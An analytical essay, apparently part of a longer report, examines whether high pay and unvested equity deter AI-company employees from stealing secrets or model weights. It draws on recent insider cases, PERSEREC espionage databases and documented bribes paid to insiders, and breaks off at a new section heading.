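On 30 September, OpenAI found a recorder behind a conference-room television, about two days after an employee allegedly hid it there. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that security cameras had shown him near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about half a dozen times that month. The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television.

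The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his wife and baby son on one-way tickets. These plans could fit either a family visit or a permanent move. He was about to begin two months of parental leave. If he had gone on leave rather than resigning, he would have remained an employee and his shares would probably have kept vesting.

Prosecutors have charged him with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty. Their statements about the evidence have changed over time:

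- In October, they told the court that his conduct could endanger national security. They also described his searches for information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials.
- In November, they said that many of the recordings on his computer involved "what may be trade secrets," and that he had uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and made transcripts with AI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.
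- The week before his bail hearing on 24 November, they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.
- At the hearing, they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer.

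The last two statements can both be true. Engineers often have trade secrets on their computers for legitimate reasons, and prosecutors would have to show that he took the material without permission and meant to use it for someone else's benefit. The evidence they have made public does not prove espionage.

Judge Alex Tse, who had refused Alfozan bail in October, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Hindustan Times reports that Alfozan must pay half the bond himself, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest, and must wear an ankle monitor. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

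Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that his lawyers portray him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Prosecutors said his request for release wrongly assumed that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights.

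If he did plant the recorder, he risked more than $1.5 million in shares, and prosecutors have not described any payment for doing it. A foreign state might have offered him something prosecutors haven't discovered. Or he may not have thought about the shares, in which case a larger grant would have made no difference.

### When insiders take files, and why

The table compares the four cases as they stood in late November 2026.

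| Person | Pay | Timing of the taking | Destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | More than $120 million in bonuses, with the last payment made after he left | About seven weeks before he resigned | His start-up, which Uber bought | Guilty plea to one count, 18-month sentence, pardon |
| Li (alleged) | About $7 million from share sales | The day of the second payment, three days before he resigned | Unknown. He had accepted a job at OpenAI, which denies receiving any secrets | Temporary restraining order against Li. xAI's separate suit against OpenAI failed |
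| Ding | Google salary and shares, amount not public | Uploads over a year, then a download less than two weeks before he left | His own company in China | Seven trade-secret convictions, nearly a year in prison, appeal pending |
| Alfozan (alleged) | $385,000 a year and a $2.2 million grant | The month before a planned leave and one-way flight | Unknown | Not-guilty plea, release on bond, trial due in January 2027 |

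All four were leaving or preparing for a long absence, and none is known to have sold anything for cash. The pattern is similar in a larger database of insider crimes, which the CERT Insider Threat Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, built mostly from court records and other public sources. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012), by Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, draws on that database and reports that very few insiders stole intellectual property to sell it. Most wanted it for a new job or a competing business, or to give to a foreign company or government.

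In 2011, Shaw and Stock reviewed research on insider theft, including CERT's, for the security company Symantec. They reported that about 65 per cent of the thieves had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. Outsiders who wanted the data had recruited about 20 per cent of them. More than half of the thieves stole within a month of leaving.

The last month is about 2 per cent of a four-year job. If half of all thefts happen in that month, thefts are about 24 times as common then as they would be if thieves acted at random times.

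The clustering of thefts just before employees leave is a serious problem for the idea that vesting deters theft. Employees who are about to leave will lose their unvested shares anyway, so the shares deter them least when they are most likely to steal. The clustering does not prove that the lost deterrent causes these thefts, because files are also most useful to someone about to start a new job.

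In response to this pattern, CERT's researchers proposed monitoring departing staff more closely in their last 30 days. An employer that starts monitoring only after an employee gives notice may be too late. Li allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned, and Levandowski downloaded most of his files several weeks before he did. To catch this kind of copying, a company has to keep its logs and review them when someone leaves.

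CERT also found that many thieves had helped to create what they took and felt entitled to it. Some were angry about being refused a raise, promotion or transfer. Better pay might have prevented some of these grievances, as it might have at the factories that cut pay in Greenberg's study. It would do less to reduce the sense of entitlement, which might be stronger in an early engineer who also owned part of the company.

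These figures probably overstate the share of thieves who are leaving their jobs. Companies often check the computers of people who resign, especially those who join a rival, and have less reason to check someone who copies a file and stays. Suppose 100 leavers and 100 people who stay steal from their employers, and employers catch 30 per cent of the leavers but only 3 per cent of the others. Leavers would then make up 30 of the 33 known thieves, or 91 per cent, although they were half of all the thieves.

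The same bias could cause CERT's data to undercount people who sell secrets. A seller who keeps the job, spends the money carefully and never shows the files to a rival's engineers may be hard to detect. The data are good evidence that many thieves want to use the material in their next job, but weaker evidence that few are willing to sell it.

### Judging deterrence from known cases

The Levandowski and Ding cases show that good pay does not rule out theft, so a security team at an AI company could not safely assume that an engineer with $10 million in shares would never steal.

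The shares may still deter theft, since employees who considered stealing but decided they had too much to lose do not appear in court records. Suppose 40 out of 10,000 engineers with very little unvested equity steal. Another 10,000 similar engineers have large unvested grants, which prevent three-quarters of the thefts, so 10 steal. If employers discover one theft in five, the public will learn of eight thieves with little equity and two with a lot.

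In this example equity prevented 30 thefts, but a reader who sees only the two rich thieves might conclude that it does not work. If the grants had no effect, there would be eight known thieves in each group. The four cases cannot be used to tell these situations apart because they don't show how many engineers were in each group or how likely employers were to catch those who stole.

News coverage adds to the problem because reporters are more interested in a thief with $120 million than in one with an ordinary salary. A company may also be more likely to sue someone who has money to recover or has joined an important competitor, and may deal quietly with cases that would embarrass it. Collecting a larger number of famous cases would not fix this, because they would over-represent the same kinds of people.

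Very few of the thousands of highly paid staff at leading AI companies face public accusations of taking technology, but that doesn't prove that high pay deters theft either. Perhaps it does, but most staff may be honest anyway, and some thefts may have gone unnoticed. The public accusations in the four cases don't centre on model weights, so the cases are even weaker evidence of what an engineer would do with a file that could be used immediately to run a leading model.

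A company could use its own records to test whether unvested shares deter staff from copying restricted files against the rules. It could compare how often the same employees do this before and after a large block of their shares vests. If unvested shares are a deterrent, the copying should become more common after the vesting date, when employees have less to lose. The company would need to analyse people who soon resign separately, since many employees leave just after vesting and some take files because they are leaving.

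Such a test would still measure minor rule-breaking rather than the sale of weights. Large blocks of shares that vest together are also becoming less common as AI companies shorten or abolish their vesting cliffs, and monthly vesting changes the amount at risk too gradually to produce a clear effect. A sudden change in the share price could help because it changes the value of everyone's unvested shares at once, but it also changes employees' sense of their own wealth, the value of their vested shares and perhaps what an outsider would pay for the company's secrets.

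## Espionage in secret state programmes: motives and payments

Engineers who take files from technology companies usually seem to want them for their next job. Spies more often keep their jobs and pass secrets to a foreign government for money, for a cause or under pressure. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps the most complete public record of spies' motives, a database of Americans who spied on their own country. The Defense Department set up the centre in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy spy.

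Herbig (2017) used this database in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* to study 209 people who began spying between 1947 and 2015. The information came mostly from open sources such as news reports and books. Some of the 209 defected, died or made plea deals before a court could convict them of espionage. The authorities stopped another 54 before they passed on any secrets.

### How often money was the motive

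The researchers assigned each person in the database one main motive, either the only one they found or the strongest of several. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, and "disgruntlement" is usually resentment about work.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
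| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 people, just under half. It was most common as a motive in the 1980s and about as common as divided loyalties after 1990. Of the 207 whose route into spying is known, 120 approached the buyer themselves, and family, friends or foreign intelligence services recruited the rest.

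The researchers did not interview the spies and had to infer their motives from published accounts. People who have been caught also tend to describe their past intentions favourably. Herbig therefore calls the ranking of motives subjective, and gives separate figures for people with one motive and people with several. Her tables can be combined to show how important money was as a motive.

| Part played by money | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
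|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only motive | 20 | 26 | 7 | 53 |
| Strongest of several | 10 | 21 | 18 | 49 |
| Weaker than another motive | 11 | 11 | 12 | 34 |
| No known part | 27 | 16 | 30 | 73 |

Among the 67 people who began spying after 1990, money was the only motive for 10 per cent, the main motive for 37 per cent and at least one motive for 55 per cent. The 28 per cent in Herbig's summary is a share of motives rather than people, as money made up 37 of the group's 134 motives.

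These distinctions matter because higher pay is most likely to sway people who spy only for money.

### Four editions of the same database

Earlier editions give different impressions, partly because they include different people. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, covered 117 people from 1945 onward, including Americans who had spied on the wartime atomic bomb project. They found 12 ideological spies in the 1940s and only nine in all the later years they covered. By the 1980s, 42 of 48 new spies were motivated at least partly by money.

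Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, expanded the database to 150 people but moved most of the wartime spies to a separate one. This removed many of the most ideological cases, so espionage in the early years looks more motivated by money in the later editions than it would if those cases were included.

The 2002 edition also reports that, among spies with a single motive, 38 of 49 in the military acted for money, compared with only 9 of 35 civilians. Eleven of those civilians acted from divided loyalties. The military spies had a median age of 25 and a high-school education, while the civilians had a median age of 39 and 16 years of education. AI engineers are more like the civilians, so the overall figures may overstate the share of potential spies among them who would act only for money.

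The surge in the 1980s came partly from young servicemen trying to sell secrets, often ineptly. Wood and Wiskoff found that the authorities stopped 28 of that decade's 48 spies at the first attempt. The government had often dealt with spies quietly to avoid revealing secrets in court, but the Carter administration began prosecuting aggressively in 1977, and new laws made it easier to protect classified evidence. Some of the apparent increase in spying for money may therefore be due to more prosecutions.

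*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) reported the largest change in financial motives. Among spies with a single motive, money was that motive for 47 per cent before 1980, 74 per cent in the 1980s and only 7 per cent after 1990, but the last figure represented one person. By 2017, with more cases from after 1990 included, it was 7 of 22, or 32 per cent.

Divided loyalties became more common after 1990, a finding made more secure by its appearance in three editions. However, the 2017 database counted more kinds of offence, including leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and work as an unregistered foreign agent. Traditional espionage fell from 95 per cent of cases in the 1980s to 78 per cent after 1990. Herbig thinks the rise in divided loyalties is partly due to this broader definition, as well as to closer ties between countries and more employees with connections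 abroad.

### What spies received

Most spies earned little or nothing. Herbig's 2017 report has payment information for 172 people.

| Total received | People |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 |
| $50 to $999 | 10 |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 18 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 32 |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 14 |
| $1 million or more | 4 |

Only about one in ten of these spies is known to have received $100,000 or more. Of the 94 who received nothing, the authorities stopped about half before they could deliver any secrets. Another 24 acted from conviction or divided loyalties and didn't ask for money.

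The true sums may be larger. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that published figures are often the government's best guess, based on what it could prove in court. The researchers also did not adjust the amounts for inflation, so $10,000 in the table could have bought far more in 1960 than in 2010.

Small payments can also understate what a source expects to gain. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote about 30 papers for a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo, who passed them to a Chinese contact. At $800 to $1,500 each, he would have earned no more than $45,000 in 11 years, although he had a Pentagon job and a top-secret clearance for much of that time. Another of Kuo's sources, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, received cash, gambling money and an offer of partnership in a defence consulting firm. Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan. He wanted a lucrative job after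 leaving government, which Kuo seemed to be offering.

### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

The secret of the wartime atomic bomb was comparable in value to the most advanced AI model weights, yet several of the people who spied on the project took almost no money for it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, offered his help to the Soviet Union in 1941. He worked from 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and described the plutonium bomb's design to his Soviet contacts. Fuchs was a committed communist who refused money from his American courier, Harry Gold. He later accepted £100 in Britain, which he described as a token of his commitment. American codebreakers identified him from wartime Soviet cables after he had been spying for about eight years. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

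Theodore Hall joined the Los Alamos staff at 18 and contacted Soviet officials while on leave in New York in 1944. He feared what might happen if the United States alone had the bomb, and he took no payment. Codebreakers later identified him from Soviet cables, but prosecutors would have had to reveal the secret codebreaking to use the cables in court. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him. The public learned about him only in the 1990s.

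David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, had communist sympathies too. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him as a spy through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. In June 1945, Gold paid him $500, several months' basic pay for an enlisted soldier, for information that included sketches of parts used to set off the bomb. In 1950, Rosenberg gave him about $5,000 to flee abroad. Gold's confession had already led the FBI towards Greenglass, who received a 15-year sentence.

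Fuchs and Hall behaved as though *m*, the value an insider places on the act itself, outweighed the expected loss from getting caught, so higher pay would probably not have deterred them. Greenglass might have spied without the $500, but the money probably made it easier for him to continue.

### Walker, Ames and Hanssen

John Walker, a Navy warrant officer with access to codes, was losing money on a bar when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967. He negotiated payments of $500 to $1,000 a week, several times his Navy pay, and eventually received more than $1 million. After he left the Navy in 1976, he kept spying through other people with access. He paid a friend, Jerry Whitworth, more than $300,000 and recruited his brother and son. His former wife told the FBI about him in 1984, and agents arrested him in 1985.

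Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was going through a divorce and short of money when he asked the Soviets for $50,000 in 1985. The information he gave them led to the execution of at least ten people who were secretly helping the United States. He received about $2.5 million over the next nine years, while his salary never rose above $70,000. CIA investigators noticed that he had made large bank deposits after meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in 1994.

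Ames initially said he needed the first payment to clear his debts. He later told an interviewer that the money mattered because of what it showed about him. "It said Rick Ames was not a failure," he said in an account that Herbig quotes. If both explanations are true, help with $50,000 of debt might have stopped him in 1985, but paying off the same debt later would probably not have made him quit.

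Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979, when he had a young family in an expensive New York suburb. He spied on and off for nearly 22 years. Moscow gave him about $600,000 in cash and diamonds and said it was holding another $800,000 for him in a bank. By the end, his FBI salary was roughly $100,000 a year. The United States reportedly paid a former Russian intelligence officer $7 million for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a bag with his fingerprints. Agents arrested Hanssen in February 2001.

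Hanssen said that he spied for money. Herbig cites a psychiatrist who interviewed him and two other paid spies and concluded that an intolerable sense of failure usually lies behind a spy's desire for money. This conclusion rests on what three men said about themselves after their arrest. If it is right, even a good salary may not keep someone from spying if he compares himself with more successful colleagues. Pay at AI companies is unequal enough to prompt such comparisons.

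Walker, Ames and Hanssen each sold secrets for years, so their total earnings are weak evidence of how much it took to persuade them to start. Wood and Wiskoff also found nine long-term spies whose motives changed, all towards money. An insider who begins for a cause or to help a friend may come to expect payment after overcoming the greatest psychological barrier.

### Montes, Kadish and Toebbe

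Ana Montes began working for Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1985, and she became its leading analyst on the country. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home. Cuba covered some of her expenses, but she took no salary. She was already earning a senior analyst's salary at the DIA, and a higher one would not have changed her opposition to American policy. A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996, and investigators later connected her with evidence of an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, after 16 years at the DIA, and she received a 25-year sentence.

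Ben-Ami Kadish was a mechanical engineer at a US Army arsenal who had grown up in British-ruled Palestine. Between 1979 and 1985, he took home classified documents for an Israeli official to photograph, including material on nuclear weapons, the F-15 fighter and the Patriot missile. Herbig reports that he took no money, though she notes hints that someone quietly looked after him after he retired. The FBI arrested him in 2008, 23 years after he had stopped, and his punishment was a $50,000 fine.

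Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer who worked on submarine reactors, earned about $150,000 a year. In April 2020, he posted a package to Brazil offering to sell secret documents from his job. Brazilian officials passed it to the FBI, and an undercover agent posed as the buyer. Toebbe hoped to make $5 million, but he handed over the first documents after receiving $10,000 in cryptocurrency, less than his gross pay for a month. The FBI eventually sent him $100,000 and arrested him and his wife, Diana, in October 2021.

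A judge sentenced Toebbe to more than 19 years in prison and Diana, who had acted as his lookout, to nearly 22. Toebbe blamed stress, heavy drinking and fear about American politics, as well as wanting money. He appears to have planned carefully to avoid detection, since he insisted on encryption and hid memory cards in a sandwich and a packet of chewing gum. If he put his chance of getting caught at 2 per cent and valued everything he could lose at $10 million, his expected loss was $200,000, well below the $5 million he hoped for. Raising his salary by half would barely have changed that comparison.

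### Convictions since 2015

The table lists some of the best-known American espionage convictions since 2015. The sums come mainly from prosecutors or court filings.

| Person | Post that gave access | Known payment | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Mallory | Former CIA officer | $25,000 from China | 20 years, 2019 |
| Ron Rockwell Hansen | Former DIA officer | At least $800,000 from China | 10 years, 2019 |
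| Jerry Chun Shing Lee | Former CIA officer | More than $840,000 in unexplained deposits | 19 years, 2019 |
| Peter Debbins | Former Army special forces officer | Token sums from Russia | More than 15 years, 2021 |
| Mariam Thompson | Military contract linguist | None known | 23 years, 2021 |
| Wenheng Zhao | Navy petty officer | About $15,000 from China | 27 months, 2024 |
| Victor Manuel Rocha | Former US ambassador | None known | 15 years, 2024 |
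| Jareh Dalke | Former National Security Agency employee | About $16,500 from the FBI, posing as Russia | Nearly 22 years, 2024 |
| Alexander Yuk Ching Ma | Former CIA officer | $50,000 from China, paid to him and a relative | 10 years, 2024 |
| Korbein Schultz | Army intelligence analyst | About $42,000 from someone he believed was in Hong Kong | 7 years, 2025 |
| Jinchao Wei | Navy sailor | More than $12,000 from China | More than 16 years, 2026 |

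These cases fit the older pattern of mostly small payments and mixed motives. Mallory, Hansen and Dalke all had serious debts. Debbins saw himself as a loyal son of Russia, Rocha worked for Cuba for decades out of conviction, and Thompson was in love with a man who had ties to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Zhao and Wei sold naval information for less than many technology engineers earn in a month.

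Mallory, Hansen, Lee, Ma and Dalke had all left the agencies whose secrets they sold or offered, so the agencies could no longer threaten them with dismissal. In Wood and Wiskoff's early database, 26 of 117 spies began or continued spying after leaving the job that gave them access. Unvested shares would likewise not deter a former AI engineer who remembers valuable methods or has kept a copy of the weights.

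Ma's case also shows how slowly evidence of payment can emerge. In the 2008 edition, Herbig reported that no American who had begun spying since 2000 was known to have been paid. Ma had taken his $50,000 in 2001, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2020.

### Debt, personal crises and the limits of a pay rise

People often start spying shortly after a divorce, death or other upheaval. Herbig's 2008 edition found such an event in the six to eight months before the spying began for 57 of 173 people, or 33 per cent. The 2002 edition put the proportion at a quarter. Many published accounts contain little about a spy's private life, so the true proportions are probably higher.

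A personal crisis shortly before someone began spying doesn't prove that the crisis caused it. If a third of all government employees had a divorce, bereavement, new relationship or similar event in an average eight months, about a third of spies would have had one by chance. The PERSEREC studies have no comparison group of colleagues who did not spy. The 2008 edition also counted positive events, such as a new relationship, which makes coincidences more likely.

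In the 2017 database, a financial crisis seems to have set off the spying in 16 cases, a conflict at work or with another person in another 16, a separation or divorce in five, and a threat to the spy or their family in two. Trouble with debt was much more common than a sudden financial crisis, and was reported for 68 of the 209 people.

A share grant may not help much with an urgent debt. An engineer at a private AI company could have $1.5 million in unvested shares and $1 million in vested shares, but be unable to sell any of them to pay an overdue $80,000 bill. They would have a lot to lose by stealing, but a buyer of the stolen technology could offer the cash they needed that week. A loan or an earlier chance to sell vested shares could remove this pressure, and would cost the company less than raising everybody's pay.

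Greed is harder to satisfy than financial need. Wood and Wiskoff divided 78 people who spied at least partly for money into 57 who were greedy, 16 who were in debt and five who were both. But in the 2008 edition, greed was a factor in only about a tenth of cases, and debt in roughly a third. The editions evidently used different definitions of need and greed, so we can't tell from them precisely how many people wouldn't have spied if they had been solvent.

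The 2017 figures still allow a rough estimate of how many people better pay might have deterred. Money played no known part for 73 of the 209, or 35 per cent, and for 45 per cent of those who began after 1990. Some of these people resented their treatment at work, so a raise or promotion might have deterred a few of them. Better pay would probably have made little difference to most of the others, who acted for a cause, for another person or under coercion.

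At the other extreme, 53 people spied only for money. Higher pay would not have stopped all of them, since some wanted far more than any government would pay. The other 83 had several motives, including money, and how much a raise would have affected them depended on how close they were to refusing anyway. Debt trouble, reported in a third of all cases, is a better guide to how many people might have responded to a modest sum at the right time.

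### Why caught spies are an imperfect guide

All these figures describe only known spies. Wood and Wiskoff found that money was a motive for 52 per cent of all the spies they studied but 72 per cent of those stopped at the first attempt. Ideological spies generally lasted longer. A spy who takes no money leaves no suspicious bank deposits or unexplained spending, so ideological spies may make up a larger share of undetected spies than of known ones.

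Some evidence points against a large bias of this kind. Foreign intelligence services recruited 32 people in the 2002 database, and all but one of them passed information. These skilled operations should resemble undetected spying more closely than the clumsy attempts of young servicemen do. Money was at least one motive for 21 of the 32 recruits (66 per cent) and 67 of the 94 volunteers (71 per cent). If successful professional recruitment relied mainly on people's beliefs, the difference would probably be larger.

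Government employees also had no shares to lose, so their behaviour isn't direct evidence of whether unvested equity deters spying. But many had a pension, and US law takes away the federal pension of anyone convicted of espionage. A pension of $40,000 a year for 25 years is worth $1 million, ignoring interest, which is similar to the unvested equity of the engineer with a $2 million grant. Unlike unvested shares, the pension is safe until a conviction, and it grows with service instead of shrinking.

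The risk of losing a pension evidently does not stop everyone from spying. Ames had worked at the CIA for about two decades when he began, so he had a substantial pension to lose. Half the people who started spying after 1990 were at least 40.

Most of these spies had also passed a background check for a security clearance, which looks at debts, drug use and foreign connections. Screening should remove some of the people most open to a bribe or to a foreign government's appeal. A company that checks its staff less thoroughly may therefore employ more people whom money could tempt and more with divided loyalties than the agencies did. However, Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter of the spies had no clearance when they began spying, and that at least six people kept their clearances after being checked again while they were spying.

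As with the company cases, the biggest gap is the lack of information about honest employees, so the database can't show whether better-paid staff spied less. It does give a rough idea of how rare known espionage has been. Herbig and Wiskoff count 35 active American spies in 1985, the peak year, when the Defense Department had granted about 4.3 million clearances. If all 35 held clearances, about one in every 123,000 cleared people was a known spy. At that rate, a company with 500 people who could copy its weights would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of employing a spy in a given year. The earlier example of 500 insiders assumed a risk per person more than a hundred times higher, which gave a 39 per cent chance of at least one theft.

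The lower figure understates the risk for an AI company, because it omits undetected spies and because most people with clearances never handled anything a foreign government would pay much for. The Manhattan Project is a closer comparison in that respect. It employed well over 100,000 people, but only a few thousand worked at Los Alamos, and at least three of them passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

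## What outside buyers offer and whether an employer can outbid them

Many of the spies in the PERSEREC database wanted something other than money, and most received little of it. Companies and criminal groups that want commercial secrets can rarely appeal to an insider's patriotism, so they mostly offer cash or jobs. Court papers and company statements document some of these offers.

### What buyers have paid

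Dejan Karabasevic was head of automation engineering at the Austrian subsidiary of American Superconductor (AMSC), a US company that made control software for wind turbines. AMSC's biggest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, had agreed to buy more than $800 million of its products and services. Sinovel tried to hack the software in 2010, and AMSC responded with encryption and a time limit, according to the A-CAPP Center's *Brand Protection Stories Podcast*. Sinovel then looked for an insider.

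On 26 February 2011, a Sinovel manager emailed Karabasevic an employment contract worth 11 million renminbi, or about $1.7 million, over roughly six years. The contract would have doubled his annual pay, according to the indictment quoted by Green Building Advisor. Nine days later, he secretly downloaded the source code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets* describes a single deal in which he would leave AMSC, join Sinovel and bring the code.

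An Austrian court convicted him that September. Power Magazine's *AMSC Former Employee Convicted in Sinovel Intellectual Property Case* reports three years in prison, while North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage* reports 12 months in jail and two years' probation. Both accounts would be roughly right if the court suspended two of the three years. A US judge later found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million. Sinovel paid a $1.5 million fine and agreed to give AMSC $57.5 million, much less than the $100 million or more it had owed for earlier deliveries.

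Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams stole eight components from his employer, Trenchant, and sold them to a Russian broker called Operation Zero. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes tools for breaking into phones and computers, and the components were meant only for the US government and its allies. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the broker agreed to pay $240,000 for the first tool, $2 million for the second and $500,000 for the last. The contracts were worth about $4 million in total, of which he received about $1.3 million. Over the same period, he earned more than $2.25 million from his job and became Trenchant's general manager.

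Prosecutors said Williams wanted a more luxurious life. He told the court that he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial difficulties, though he did not blame his mental state for his crimes. His lawyer said Williams had sold only the tools he thought least likely to do harm.

His position also made detection seem unlikely. He could view all activity on the secure network, and when the company began investigating a leak, it put him in charge of the inquiry. Suppose he valued everything he could lose at $5 million. Under the earlier condition for stealing, *b* > *pL*, the first $240,000 would have been worth taking only if he put his chance of getting caught below 4.8 per cent.

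He agreed to sell the eighth tool in June 2025, although he knew the FBI was investigating. The seven earlier sales had already put his job and freedom at risk, so one more added relatively little to his possible punishment. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. He must also pay $11.3 million in restitution, Zero Day reports.

An employee at Tesla's Nevada factory turned down a comparable sum. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian who had met him years before, contacted him in July 2020 and asked him to put malicious software on the company's network. Kriuchkov's group planned to copy data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid. The group hoped to extort $4 million, Fortune (2020) reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* puts the payment promised to the employee at $1 million, but the judge later put it at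 $500,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*. The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten months, most of which he had already served, followed by deportation.

Kriuchkov also tried to make the crime seem safe. According to the complaint quoted by SecureWorld, he claimed that an insider from an earlier attack still worked for the victim three and a half years later, and that his group's technical staff could prevent anyone from tracing the software. Such assurances can greatly reduce the bribe a buyer has to pay. If getting caught would cost an insider $5 million, persuading them that the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent rather than 20 per cent lowers the smallest bribe they would accept from $1 million to $250,000.

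At Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, criminals paid customer support staff outside the United States to copy customers' names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents, according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). The criminals then demanded $20 million from the company. Security Boulevard's *Coinbase Says Breach May Cost $400 Million, Issues $20 Million Bounty* (2025) reports that Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' conviction.

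Coinbase did not disclose how much the agents were paid. Customers who sued TaskUs, a company that supplied some of the support staff, allege that one worker in India got $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent.

| Case | Offered to the insider | Value of what was taken or sought | Offer as a share of that value |
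|---|---|---|---|
| Karabasevic, 2011 | $1.7 million in pay over about six years | More than $550 million lost by AMSC | About 0.3% |
| Williams, 2022–2025 | About $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million | $35 million lost by his employer | 11% promised, 4% received |
| Tesla, 2020 | $500,000 or $1 million | $4 million hoped for from extortion | 12.5% or 25% |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Allegedly $200 per photograph to one worker | $20 million demanded; $180 million to $400 million in estimated costs | Unknown |

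The percentages are only a rough comparison, because a victim can lose much more than a thief gains. The $35 million loss in Williams's case is also uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he admitted causing that loss, but he had earlier given the FBI the same figure for just two of the eight tools, and the court ordered much less in restitution.

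Buyers can pay so little because they only have to offer what one insider will accept, however much the secret is worth. AMSC could easily have matched Sinovel's first offer. Doubling Karabasevic's pay would have cost about $850,000 over the six years, and doubling the pay of 50 equally paid colleagues would have cost $42.5 million. But Sinovel stood to avoid paying AMSC more than $800 million, so it could have raised its offer many times over.

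An insider also has to worry about whether the buyer will pay, since no court will enforce the promise. Kriuchkov said he would pay only after the employee had introduced the software, and Williams had received about a third of what his contracts promised when he was arrested. If an insider thinks there is a 50% chance that the buyer will cheat, a $1 million offer is worth only $500,000.

### Job offers, talent programmes and founders' shares

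China's central and local governments run talent programmes, which offer bonuses, research funding and other benefits to scientists and engineers abroad who come to work in China. Reuters reported in 2023 that one programme, Qiming, typically paid signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and helped recruits buy homes. Joining such a programme is often legal, and recruits may bring only their skills.

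These programmes can still encourage theft, because applicants have to convince officials that they can build something China needs, and an employer's designs would make a proposal more convincing. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, applied to several programmes while working for US technology companies, and a court later sentenced him to nearly four years in prison for stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he wrote that because he worked for an American military contractor, he "took a risk" by travelling to China for the programmes. He thought he could contribute to China's advanced military chips, so money was probably not his only motive.

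Linwei Ding, who also applied to a talent programme, had already founded his own company. A founder can profit from stolen technology without selling it, because it can make the founder's shares more valuable. Suppose an engineer owns 20 per cent of a start-up that would be worth $100 million if it succeeded and nothing otherwise. If stolen designs raise its chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent, the engineer's stake becomes worth $1 million more on average. That is as tempting as a $1 million bribe, but no recruiter has to approach the engineer, so colleagues have no approach to report.

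AI companies have made much larger offers to hire people legally. In summer 2025, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million from Meta before accepting roughly $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. Williams risked prison for contracts with the Russian broker that promised less than 2 per cent of the amount Deitke accepted.

A famous researcher can therefore make much more money by changing jobs than by accepting a bribe of the size seen in these cases. But a system administrator may have better access to model weights than a leading researcher, and rivals offer administrators only a small pay rise because their skills are less rare. This makes the administrator a more likely target for a buyer looking for the cheapest person with access, as support agents were at Coinbase.

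### When a buyer can hire instead of steal

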